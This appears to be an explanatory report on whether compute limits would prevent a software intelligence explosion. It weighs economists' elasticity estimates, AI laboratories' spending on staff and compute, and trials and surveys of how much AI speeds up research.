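Tom Davidson answered in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note. He puts economists' estimates of rho between −1.2 and −0.15, which implies a ceiling between about 2 and 100. He gives several reasons to expect rho to be closer to 0 in AI research.

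Estimates of how easily labour and capital substitute for each other may not extrapolate to AI research. In the data behind them, the ratio of labour to capital often varies only about twofold, whereas automation could raise the ratio of researchers to compute many thousandfold. Economists use the CES function largely because it is mathematically convenient, and nobody has tested it over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust a ceiling on AI progress calculated from factory data, but not to assume that the true ceiling is higher, because substitution could also become harder as the ratio grows.

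Davidson also argues that substitution is easier in the long run. A factory that suddenly gains workers has to wait for new machines, but over decades, people invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. Charles Jones suggested in 2003 that this explains why a rho of 0 fits long-run growth even though short-run estimates are lower. Davidson adds that AI researchers who think very fast might reorganise their work in days or weeks.

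The manufacturing study supports only part of this. When Oberfield and Raval followed individual plants over time, the elasticity rose from 0.21 in the short run to 0.34 in the long run, still far from 1. Their main estimates already reflect long-run choices, since local wage differences are very persistent, but they leave out new technology that responds to wages. In their model, including it would move the elasticity towards 1 but not past it. An AI laboratory might also need experiments to find out which new ways of working succeed, in which case fast thinking alone would not be enough.

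His next point is that factory data measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. A sixfold gain from existing levels of talent is hard to reconcile with a 5.7-fold limit on the gain from unlimited superhuman labour. But the survey is weak evidence because it collected only eight guesses and did not measure research output.

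Better researchers could also choose better experiments and stop failing ones early. The possible gain depends on how much compute laboratories now waste. If researchers learn nothing from nine in ten experiments, perfect judgement would make the same chips ten times as productive, but if they learn nothing from only half, it would at most double the chips' productivity. Davidson does not estimate the wasted share.

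Laboratories could also run ten times as many experiments with the same compute by making each one a tenth of the size. This works only if small runs predict the results of large ones, and the Transformer, the most valuable innovation in the study by Gundlach and colleagues, had a much smaller advantage at small scale.

A sceptic might therefore say that the scarce input is experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Davidson replies that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because training runs have grown much faster than the total supply of AI compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. However, research labour grew enormously over the same decade and could have made up for the decline. A single laboratory may not even have faced a decline, because if its training runs and research budget both grow a hundredfold, it can run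 as many experiments at 1% of full size as before.

Davidson also expects algorithms to reduce the compute that experiments need, which would raise the ceiling. He thinks researchers have several routes to better AI, such as building better tools around existing models, and that only one of them has to work without much compute. In a CES function, by contrast, the scarcest input limits output.

After discussing with AI researchers what they could do with abundant labour, he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. He therefore thinks rho is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

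This last step uses the CES function in reverse, inferring a value of rho from a judgement about the maximum speed of research. If the function is unreliable far from the data, as Davidson argues, so is the inference. His range for rho is best understood as a restatement of his view about the maximum speed, with no independent measurement supporting it.

Forethought reasons that values of rho within this range give similar results until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude, so compute would not hold back the early stages of an explosion. This is only loosely true of the speed of research, since a thousand times as many researchers would raise research input tenfold at rho = −0.2 and 32-fold at rho = 0. It is less true of self-sustaining acceleration, which in the example above ends after a 5.4-fold improvement at rho = −0.2 and never ends at rho = 0.

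Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks. He defines such an explosion as effective training compute rising by at least five orders of magnitude in less than a year, without more hardware.

### Greenblatt's argument from history

Ryan Greenblatt objects that a low rho does not fit the history of AI. He estimates that since 2012, when the image classifier AlexNet showed how well deep learning could work, the compute available for experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four. Compute per unit of labour has therefore risen at least 10,000-fold.

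With rho at −0.4, such a change should have made one of the inputs almost useless at one end of the period. If researchers and compute have equal weight today, researchers would have had a weight of about 2% in 2012, and doubling their number would have raised research input by only 1.5%. Greenblatt thinks more researchers would clearly have helped even three or four years before he wrote, when laboratories had about a hundredth as much compute.

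But the price of compute relative to researchers' wages has also fallen by orders of magnitude, and a laboratory will buy more of whichever input gets cheaper even if the two are complements. The growth in compute per researcher therefore cannot show on its own whether they are substitutes, because sigma also depends on how far the relative price fell. If compute per researcher rose 10,000-fold while compute's relative price fell 1,000-fold, sigma would be 4/3, or about 1.3. If the price instead fell 100,000-fold, sigma would be 4/5, or 0.8.

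Greenblatt also argues that if the inputs were complements, compute's share of spending should have shrunk as chips became cheaper, and he thinks it clearly has not. This is stronger evidence for a high sigma, unless something else increased the need for compute.

Davidson accepts the objection to the simple version of the model, but finds it weaker if the second input is the number of experiments near the size of the largest training runs. These experiments have grown as chips have become cheaper, so laboratories must buy more compute to run the same number. With this input, the ratio of experiments to researchers would have changed much less than 10,000-fold, and the history would not rule out a rho of −0.4.

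Greenblatt also imagines a company with OpenAI's computers but slower and less talented researchers, who might make progress at a tenth of OpenAI's speed. He argues that if worse researchers would slow progress that much, better ones should speed it up by a similar factor, since it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of talent stopped at OpenAI's current level.

However, when inputs are complements, cutting labour slows research more than adding labour speeds it up, without any coincidence. At rho = −0.4, starting from equal weights, cutting effective labour to a tenth makes research about 4.1 times slower, while raising it tenfold makes research only 2.4 times faster. Companies start near equal weights because they choose how much to spend on each input and have no reason to buy far more of one than they can use.

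### Software and hardware growing together

Tamay Besiroglu, one of the researchers behind Epoch AI's software estimates, notes that in several kinds of software, algorithms have tended to improve about as fast as hardware has grown, both before and after deep learning. He sees this as evidence of complementarity. Epoch AI estimates that both rates are about three- to fourfold a year in AI, the fastest of any software field it has examined.

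The pattern suggests that compute contributes to software progress, but it would also appear if sigma were 1 or higher. With a Cobb-Douglas function, fields where compute grows faster also have faster software progress, even though neither input caps progress. Epoch AI says the pattern cannot show how complementary compute and researchers are.

A better test is whether progress follows the slower-growing input when the inputs grow at different rates, as it should if they are strong complements. On the figures cited earlier, AI hardware has grown about 3.3-fold a year and laboratory staff about 2.4-fold. If rho is −0.4, ten years of such growth would reduce compute's weight from an assumed 0.5 to about 0.22, and progress would increasingly depend on the number of researchers. Progress that kept pace with compute would therefore be slight evidence against strong complementarity, if raw compute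 is the right input.

Other causes could produce the same pattern. Investors who become excited about a field pay for both chips and researchers. Faster hardware can make existing ideas worth using, as larger training runs did for the Transformer. In some fields, such as SAT solvers, the estimate of algorithmic progress was based on the rate of hardware progress, so the match is partly assumed.

### From factories to laboratories

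Even if AI research resembled manufacturing, it would be unclear which manufacturing estimate to use. About a third of the substitution that Oberfield and Raval measured came from customers moving between plants. A laboratory with a fixed set of projects is more like a single plant, and plant-level elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 imply a ceiling between 1.3 and 2. A laboratory that can move staff to projects that need less compute is more like an industry, and the average industry-level elasticity of 0.68 in 1987 implies a ceiling of about 4.4.

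The work also differs. Factory workers operate machines, so extra workers soon have none to operate, whereas researchers decide what their computers should do and can sometimes replace an experiment with more thought. This is a reason to expect a higher sigma in research, but factory data cannot be used to calculate how much higher.

The manufacturing evidence therefore supports the modest starting assumption that inputs of this kind are usually complements, so a forecast that sets sigma to 1 needs a specific justification. But the evidence cannot determine rho precisely enough to show whether acceleration would end after a twofold or a thousandfold improvement.

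Forecasters who start from this evidence can still reach very different estimates of sigma. Tadepalli uses a central value of 0.61 and a range from 0 to 0.83, while Davidson's preferred range runs from 0.83 to 1. Tadepalli finds that uncertainty about sigma accounts for only about 2% of the uncertainty over whether an explosion occurs in his model. But his model leaves out experimental compute, so this does not mean that sigma matters little for compute bottlenecks.

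## Compute and researchers in AI laboratories

Factory data are a poor guide to AI research, but AI companies' records could replace them. Computing has become far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and how laboratories changed their mix of the two is evidence about sigma. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* uses figures for four companies: OpenAI for 2016–2024, Google's DeepMind for 2014–2024, Anthropic for 2022–2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2023–2024. The regressions use 27 yearly observations, but those date ranges cover only 25 company-years.

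Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu got two contradictory estimates of sigma from these figures. If research depends on the total amount of compute, sigma is about 2.6, and researchers can easily substitute for compute. If it depends on the number of experiments run at the scale of the largest training runs, sigma is about 0, and they cannot.

### From prices to sigma

A laboratory that minimises its costs spends until the last dollar on researchers, L, and the last dollar on experimental compute, E, add the same amount of research. For a CES function with a weight of a on researchers, this first-order condition gives

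E / L = ( ((1 − a) / a) × (w / p) )^sigma

where w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Taking logarithms turns this into a straight line:

log(E / L) = constant + sigma × log(w / p)

The slope of the line is sigma.

Whitfill and Wu estimated this slope by linear regression, with a separate constant for each company to remove lasting differences between them. The method assumes that each company chooses the cheapest mix of researchers and compute for the research it does, but needs no theory of how much the company spends on research in total or on training and serving its models. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

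Companies publish few of the necessary figures, so most of the data rest on guesses.

| Quantity | Source | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Total headcount from PitchBook, a business database | Researchers are a constant share of staff |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by company and year | In a year with no major release, compute equals the previous year's |
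| Research compute | One third of training compute | A ratio that The Information, a news outlet, reported for OpenAI in 2024 holds for every company and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018); job postings and salary websites for the rest | For the rest, salary is 40% of total pay |
| Price of compute | Rental price per arithmetic operation of the chips each company probably used | The guessed mix of chips is right |

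A proportional error in headcount biases sigma if it grows or shrinks over time, but not if it stays constant. For example, if PitchBook's headcounts are always double the number of actual researchers, measured compute per researcher is half its true value every year, and the slope is unchanged.

### Two estimates of sigma

The straight line above treats a unit of compute as equally useful in 2014 and 2024, although experiments may have had to grow with the largest training runs. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a version in which research depends on the number of frontier-scale experiments, which is research compute divided by the compute in the company's training runs, T. Each such experiment costs p × T. Putting this quantity and this price into the first-order condition gives

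log(E / L) = constant + sigma × log(w / p) + (1 − sigma) × log(T)

The next table shows both estimates of sigma, with standard errors in brackets, for the full data and for several checks.

| Data | Observations | Raw compute | Frontier-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies and years | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
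| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

A negative sigma is impossible in the model, but the main frontier-scale estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0.

These standard errors are calculated as if the data were accurate. Whitfill and Wu also simulated random errors in each variable, sized to reflect their doubts about the sources. That raised the standard errors on the main estimates to 0.66 for raw compute and 0.42 for frontier-scale experiments. The corresponding 95% intervals are about 1.3 to 3.9 and about −0.9 to 0.7. The second interval just includes the factory value of 0.7 and lies below the range of 0.83 to 1 that Davidson prefers.

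The checks are qualitatively similar to the main results for the frontier-scale column but not for raw compute, although Whitfill and Wu describe them as similar overall. For raw compute, calculating compute prices differently lowers sigma from 2.58 to 0.89, which makes researchers and compute weak complements. With equal starting weights, a sigma of 0.89 would limit research input to about 330 times its starting level. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too imprecise to exclude values below 1. The evidence that researchers can replace raw compute is therefore weaker than the main estimate suggests.

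The two versions imply different conditions for automated research to accelerate progress. If sigma is above 1, an r above 1 is enough. If sigma is below 1 and there is no saving on experiments, progress accelerates only if beta is negative. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative beta implausible because research by a fixed number of people would then already be speeding up.

### Why the estimates disagree

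The same history can support both answers, as a simplified example shows. Suppose that a laboratory's number of researchers and their wages stay constant while the price of compute falls to a tenth of its earlier level. The laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research compute, so its spending on compute rises tenfold. Its largest training run also grows 100-fold.

| Size of a useful experiment | Price of one experiment | Experiments per researcher | Implied sigma |
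|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | Falls to a tenth | 100 times as many | 2 |
| Grows 10-fold | Unchanged | 10 times as many | None fits |
| Grows 100-fold, like the largest run | 10 times as high | Unchanged | 0 |

If useful experiments stay the same size, their price fell, and the laboratory bought so many more that they took up a larger share of its budget, as a buyer would do with a substitute. If useful experiments instead grow with the largest run, the laboratory bought just as many even though their price rose tenfold, which is how a buyer treats something it cannot do without.

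In the middle row, the laboratory runs ten times as many experiments per researcher although the relative price of experiments has not changed. No value of sigma can explain this, so something else must have made experiments more valuable, such as a new research method that relies on them more heavily. If such changes occurred, they would also distort the estimates in the other two rows.

Choosing between the two versions would require knowing how large an experiment must be for its result to hold for the largest training runs, and how that size changes as those runs grow. If researchers can always learn from runs a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many experiments each year than if every run were full-sized, but sigma stays the same. If the fraction shrinks as training runs grow, raw compute becomes the better measure.

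The evidence is mixed on whether small experiments predict results at full scale. OpenAI's small runs predicted some properties of GPT-4, but the Transformer's advantage was much smaller at small scale. Laboratories could test this with their own records by checking how often the best method in small experiments was still the best at full scale.

### Problems with the frontier-scale estimate

In an online post about their results, Whitfill and Wu said that they would choose the frontier-scale version if they had to pick one, and that compute could therefore be a major bottleneck. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate of sigma, but the estimate fell from 2.58 to −0.10. They acknowledged that this argument is not conclusive, because adding a variable can increase the bias if both versions are wrong.

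The argument is weaker still because they set research compute to one third of training compute, which puts training compute on both sides of the equation. Any random increase in a company's compute in a given year then raises both sides. Adding training compute would therefore probably change the estimate of sigma even if raw compute were the right measure.

The fixed ratio also means every company runs the same number of frontier-scale experiments every year, so only headcount can identify sigma. The frontier-scale estimate measures how far staff numbers fall, at a given level of training compute, when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. They hardly fell, so the estimate of sigma is near 0. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per researcher, but that isn't evidence of a good model, because almost the same quantity is on both sides. Whitfill and Wu warn that the sigma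 estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio of research to training compute changed a lot.

That ratio has changed. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet OpenAI trained GPT-5, its flagship model of 2025, with less compute than the earlier GPT-4.5. It could therefore run more experiments at the scale of its latest flagship than a fixed ratio would imply. These figures come from just after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, but they show that the ratio can change quickly.

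### Prices, hiring and trends

One critic calculated that the research compute the data attribute to OpenAI for 2023 and 2024 would cost about $30 million, although the company is known to have spent at least $1 billion on research compute in 2024 alone. Whitfill and Wu replied that such an error does not change sigma if it is unrelated to relative prices. They conceded that it should make readers less certain, since nobody outside the companies knows how they separate research from training.

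Another critic doubted that AI companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. He guessed that Anthropic's research would go 1.5 times as fast with twice the researchers and 1.18 times as fast with twice the compute. If so, the cheapest mix would have Anthropic spending about 2.5 times as much on researchers as on research compute. The best available figures are for OpenAI, which spent only 0.7 times as much on researchers as on research compute in 2024.

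Slow hiring and chip discounts could explain such a gap. A laboratory that cannot find and train new staff quickly may buy compute even when researchers would be better value at their current wage. In the regression, this would look like a willingness to substitute compute for people. Large buyers may also get discounts on chips. If the listed price fell tenfold in the simplified laboratory above but the price it paid fell twentyfold, sigma for raw compute would be 1.5 instead of 2. Whitfill and Wu accept that both problems could bias their estimates, especially if the problems worsened as the companies grew.

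The price of compute also doesn't account for better algorithms. If algorithmic progress made each unit of compute ten times as useful for experiments, the simplified laboratory's effective compute per researcher rose 1,000-fold while its effective price fell 100-fold. Sigma for raw compute would again be 1.5. This correction moves the estimate towards 1 but not past it. It doesn't affect the frontier-scale version, where better algorithms increase the effective compute of experiments and training runs by the same factor.

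The hardest problem to fix is collinearity, because compute became cheaper, training runs grew and companies expanded in the same years. Rising productivity could also have raised both researchers' wages and the amount of compute each of them could use. To deal with this, Whitfill and Wu used only the part of the price changes predicted by local wages for skilled workers, since an AI company has little influence over those wages. The results barely changed. But local wages can also rise over a decade, so this method doesn't remove the effect of shared trends.

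Even with better data, the companies' past choices would not show how far faster or more talented researchers could replace experiments. The factory data have the same limitation. Sigma may also change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, automated research could speed up for a while and then slow down.

### OpenAI's research budget in 2024

Under the rule from Cunningham and colleagues, a laboratory's spending shares show how much an extra 1% of each input adds to research. The Information reported that OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Taken at face value, these figures give researchers a weight of 41%.

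Both figures are uncertain. Epoch AI notes that the $1 billion spreads the cost of research compute over several years, and Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on it in 2024. OpenAI spent another $3 billion on what it called training compute, but nobody outside the company knows how it separated training from research. The figures come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, so they include a forecast for the last three months of the year.

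Epoch AI therefore added the two categories together, which gives $5 billion for research and development. Using the likely number of chips, running times and rental prices, it then estimated that the final training runs behind OpenAI's released models cost only about $500 million. The other $4.5 billion paid for experiments, generating synthetic data and training models that OpenAI never released.

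Salaries may also understate what researchers cost, because much of their pay at AI companies is in shares. If salaries are 40% of total pay, as Whitfill and Wu assume, OpenAI's staff cost $1.75 billion. The table shows how these choices affect the weight on researchers.

| Research compute | Weight if staff cost $0.7 billion | Weight if staff cost $1.75 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion, as reported | 41% | 64% |
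| $2 billion, after Epoch AI's adjustment | 26% | 47% |
| $4.5 billion, all but final training runs | 13% | 28% |

Forecasters have often assumed a weight of one half. With that weight, a sigma of 1, and experiments that don't get cheaper, fully automated research would speed itself up only if r exceeded 2. The weights in the table give thresholds from 1.6 to 7.4. Even the lower weights may be too high, because the salary figure does not separate researchers from other staff.

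### Newer accounts

Like OpenAI, two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent most of their research and development compute on something other than final training runs, according to estimates by Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Both companies disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of each company's final runs and compared it with spending on research and development compute in a slightly earlier period, because companies pay for a model's development months before they release it.

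| Company | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Other compute per dollar of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

About 40% of MiniMax's spending on final training runs went to one video model, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Excluding the company's video models lowers the share of spending that went to final runs to 12.2%, which is a lower bound because the total still includes video research.

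These ratios differ greatly from the one-third ratio of research to training compute that Whitfill and Wu used. Some of the gap arises because OpenAI apparently counts much more than final runs as training. Some may also come from measuring compute in dollars rather than operations. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer operations.

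Anthropic published its own figures in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before it offered shares to the public. The company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of the 2026 amount went to training, research and internal use, almost five times as much as in the first half of 2025.

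AI laboratories' use of their own models now makes it harder to measure research inputs separately. When Anthropic's staff run its Claude models to write code or plan experiments, the compute does the work of researchers. A single total for compute then combines research labour with experiments, so the split between staff and compute no longer gives the weight on each input. Anthropic describes compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and, as Tom's Hardware notes, doesn't disclose how it divides compute between training, research and serving. In an earlier comparison of company spending, Epoch AI could separate staff costs at MiniMax and Z.ai but not at Anthropic.

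The filing also gives a reason to doubt that spending reflects the value of compute. Anthropic reports that it has consistently had too little compute to meet customer demand, and it links its revenue to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead. If a laboratory cannot get more chips at the current price, an extra chip is worth more to it than it costs, and compute's share of spending understates its importance. Because capacity is bought so far ahead, this year's mix of inputs also partly reflects last year's forecasts.

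### Estimating sigma from budgets

With accounts from several years, an economist could calculate sigma from the change in spending:

sigma = 1 + (change in log of compute spending / staff spending) / (change in log of w / p)

For example, suppose compute becomes 30% cheaper relative to wages and the ratio of compute spending to staff spending doubles. Sigma would appear to be about 2.9, but the same figures would result if sigma were 0.5 and a new method made experiments much more valuable. Reinforcement learning may have done this, because it requires a model to attempt many tasks during training.

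Accounts can therefore show that compute has become more important, but not whether researchers could manage with less of it. To find that out, economists need either a change in the price or supply of compute that is unrelated to new research methods, such as an unexpected delay in chip deliveries, or an experiment that varies researchers' access to compute.

### Older estimates from computer vision

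Research papers offer another way to measure the weight on compute, because they report results as well as inputs. Besiroglu and colleagues collected 151 deep learning models that classified photographs or located objects in them, from papers published between 2012 and 2021. For each paper, they measured how much the new model improved on those it was compared with, and related this improvement to the compute used and the quality of the research team.

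A neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers measured the team's quality. The network compressed its information about each paper's authors, such as their earlier publications, into a single number and used it to predict how often other researchers would cite the paper and how prestigious a journal or conference would publish it. That number served as the measure of research labour, and it predicted citations far better than simple counts of earlier publications did.

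| Task | Effect of 1% more compute | Effect of 1% more research labour | Implied share for compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying photographs | 0.11–0.14% | 0.25–0.35% | 29–31% |
| Locating objects | 0.25% | 0.32–0.35% | 41–44% |
| Both together | 0.15–0.18% | 0.28–0.30% | 34–37% |

Deep learning research already depended more heavily on capital than most American science and engineering, where equipment accounts for 3% to 20% of spending. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that if all American research became as capital-intensive as computer vision, productivity growth would rise from its long-run average of 1.2% a year to between 2.1% and 2.4%. Compute accumulates with investment, while population limits the number of scientists.

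They also estimated sigma by testing whether research progressed faster or slower when the mix of compute and labour was very uneven. If the inputs were strong complements, a team with much of one and little of the other would progress unusually slowly. The estimates clustered tightly around 1 and were slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data.

This is the only estimate of sigma for AI research that comes from results instead of spending, so it doesn't assume that laboratories minimise their costs. But it counts the compute used to train the model in the paper and leaves out the compute used in the experiments that led to it. A team with more chips can train a larger model and get a better score without discovering anything. The estimate may therefore reflect how accuracy rises with compute more than how researchers use experiments.

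The measure of research labour also has no natural unit. Sigma depends on how quickly the benefit of extra labour diminishes, so an equally good scale that stretched the differences between the best teams could give a different value. The estimate cannot show what would happen if compute stayed fixed while research labour rose a thousandfold, because no team in the data was in that position.

### Half a century of computing

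*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) covers a longer period and gives compute a smaller weight. It tries to explain AI progress since the 1970s with a Cobb-Douglas function of computing power and labour. The weight on compute is set to 0.2 because, according to national accounts, staff received about 80% of the value added by American research and development companies in 2017.

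They measured computing power by dividing American investment in computers by the price of processing speed and allowing for depreciation. For labour, they counted computer scientists and systems analysts. They compared the model's predictions with papers, patents, chess ratings, two standard tests of AI and a new index that combines results on thousands of tests. They fitted only the overall level of each series, not its growth.

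The model explained between 66% and 93% of the variation in these measures. Douglas and Verstyuk emphasise that computing power doubled about every two years while papers and patents doubled every ten, as a weight of 0.2 on computing power implies. But that calculation omits labour. The number of computer scientists also grew, and with a weight of 0.8, that growth should have made papers and patents grow faster than they did.

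Results on AI tests, by contrast, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, much faster than the model predicts. Douglas and Verstyuk suggest that this is partly because AI's share of all computing rose, whereas their model holds it constant. They note that the revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, grew from 1% of American investment in computer equipment in 2001 to 18% in 2022. A larger weight on compute would also help explain the gap.

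The model provides no evidence about sigma, because the Cobb-Douglas function fixes it at 1. The good fit is not strong evidence for the weight of 0.2, since most steadily growing series fit one another well. The weight comes from companies that do all kinds of research, but OpenAI's accounts suggest that compute matters far more in an AI laboratory.

### A model of research at constant compute

Some forecasters respond to these conflicting estimates by setting sigma aside. They argue that a CES function describes how researchers and compute combine at a given moment, whereas an intelligence explosion depends on how discoveries improve both inputs over time.

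They start from the Jones equation with a fixed stock of chips and AI doing all the research. Let c be the percentage increase in the pace of progress when a 1% rise in A makes experiments more efficient, and d the increase when the same rise in A makes AI researchers more effective. Then

(1/A)(dA/dt) = constant × A^(c + d − beta)

Progress accelerates if c + d is greater than beta. The table applies this condition to Erdil and colleagues' estimated exponents for Stockfish (lambda of 0.39 and beta of 0.48), with equal weights on researchers and experiments.

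| Effect of better algorithms | c | d | Growth rate after A has risen 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More AI researchers | 0 | 0.20 | 0.14 times the initial rate |
| More AI researchers and more experiments | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.56 times |
| The same, with AI researchers also becoming more capable | 0.20 | 0.39 | 2.2 times |

The last row assumes that greater capability is worth as much as greater numbers, which doubles d. The same history of diminishing returns is therefore compatible with either a sharp slowdown or a sustained acceleration.

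The model still makes an assumption about substitution, because keeping c and d constant amounts to assuming that sigma is 1. If researchers and experiments are complements and AI labour grows faster than the number of experiments, d falls as experiments become scarce. In the extreme case that the frontier-scale estimate describes, with sigma at 0 and no saving on experiments, c and d are both 0 once experiments are the scarce input, so growth slows at the full rate that beta implies.

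The model's proponents consider d the most important unknown for forecasters to measure, because no earlier field of research made discoveries that improved its own workforce. Forecasters cannot get a value for d from company accounts or from the history of other technologies.

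## Surveys, trials and experiments on research output

AI systems already write code, run experiments and analyse results in AI laboratories. Researchers can therefore measure some of AI's effect on research as it happens, without assuming that software resembles people or that compute resembles factory machines.

Estimates of AI uplift from surveys, trials and experiments range from a slowdown to a twelvefold gain, partly because they refer to different quantities, such as speed on a task, a person's output or a laboratory's progress. Suppose AI makes a researcher three times as fast at coding, which used to take half of her time. If the elasticity of substitution (sigma) between coding and her other work is 1, her total output rises by a factor of 3^0.5, or 1.7. If every researcher's output in her laboratory rises by that factor, labour has a weight of one half in the laboratory's research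 input, and compute stays the same, the laboratory's progress speeds up by a factor of at most 1.3. Only this gain in the laboratory's progress enters a forecast directly.

### Randomised trials

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on tasks randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took about 20% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown may not apply to later tools, so the more lasting finding is that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

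*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time per task by 18% for developers from the first trial and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals run from a substantial saving to a 9% increase in time, so AI may have slowed either group down.

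Becker and colleagues think the new data are unreliable and the estimated gain is probably too low. Many more developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it could not measure working time properly when a developer ran several agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) at once.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, an outside analysis by TFD (2026), found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most became an estimated 25% faster. The developers who stayed in the trial therefore gained modestly even where AI suited the work, but those who refused to join may have gained much more.

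A newer design avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

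The pilot's comparison is closer to what forecasters need than a comparison with no AI, because the feedback loop depends on how much research a more capable model adds. Cunningham and colleagues list a randomised trial of extra capability among the data they most want. But the pilot covers one task with a clear numerical score, and AI helps most with such tasks.

### What people report about themselves

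Surveys can include people who refuse to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded.

The two answers differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Someone who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a day has worked much faster, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project, and without AI nobody would have built it.

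METR gives several reasons to distrust even the lower figures. Only about 2% of the people it emailed took part. Its own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. The median respondent also recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's trial was finding a slowdown among a different group of people.

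Records of people's work can replace some of the guessing. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts from seven of its staff who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and asked an AI model how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from 1.5-fold to 13-fold. These figures are best read as upper bounds because they cover only tasks that staff chose to give to AI, some of which would not have been worth doing by hand.

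The best-known figure from inside an AI company comes from the system card (the safety and capability report that accompanies a model) for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. In a Slack poll of 130 staff, respondents estimated their productivity gain at about fourfold, but the card describes the effect on Anthropic's overall pace as "well short of" a doubling.

Both statements can be true if labour has a low enough weight in research. A fourfold gain in labour raises research input 2.1-fold if labour's weight is 0.55, but only 1.5-fold if it is 0.28, as one reading of OpenAI's accounts implies. The simpler explanation is that staff overestimated the gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* points out that the poll's central term is ambiguous. Taken literally, a fourfold gain would mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee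 did four hours of work in each hour without it.

Managers seem to give lower estimates. Staff using Opus 4.6, released before Mythos Preview, reported a median gain of 100%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in February 2026 that coding models sped up the company by perhaps 15–20%. Some of the gap exists because staff were estimating their own output and Amodei was estimating the whole company's progress. METR recommends asking managers and productivity researchers instead of individual staff, because they are used to judging what spending on AI tools achieves.

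### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also counts lines of code, and its contributors merged eight times as many per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, calculated what this implies for a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps only with coding, and that people divide their time in the most productive way.

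With a sigma of 1 between coding and other work, the answer is 8^0.5, or 2.83. For any other sigma, let g be the speed-up per hour of coding and U the researcher's uplift. Then

U = (0.5 × g^(sigma − 1) + 0.5)^(1/(sigma − 1))

and

increase in code = g^sigma / U^(sigma − 1)

Kwa sets the increase in code to 8 and solves for g and U.

| sigma between coding and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
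|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
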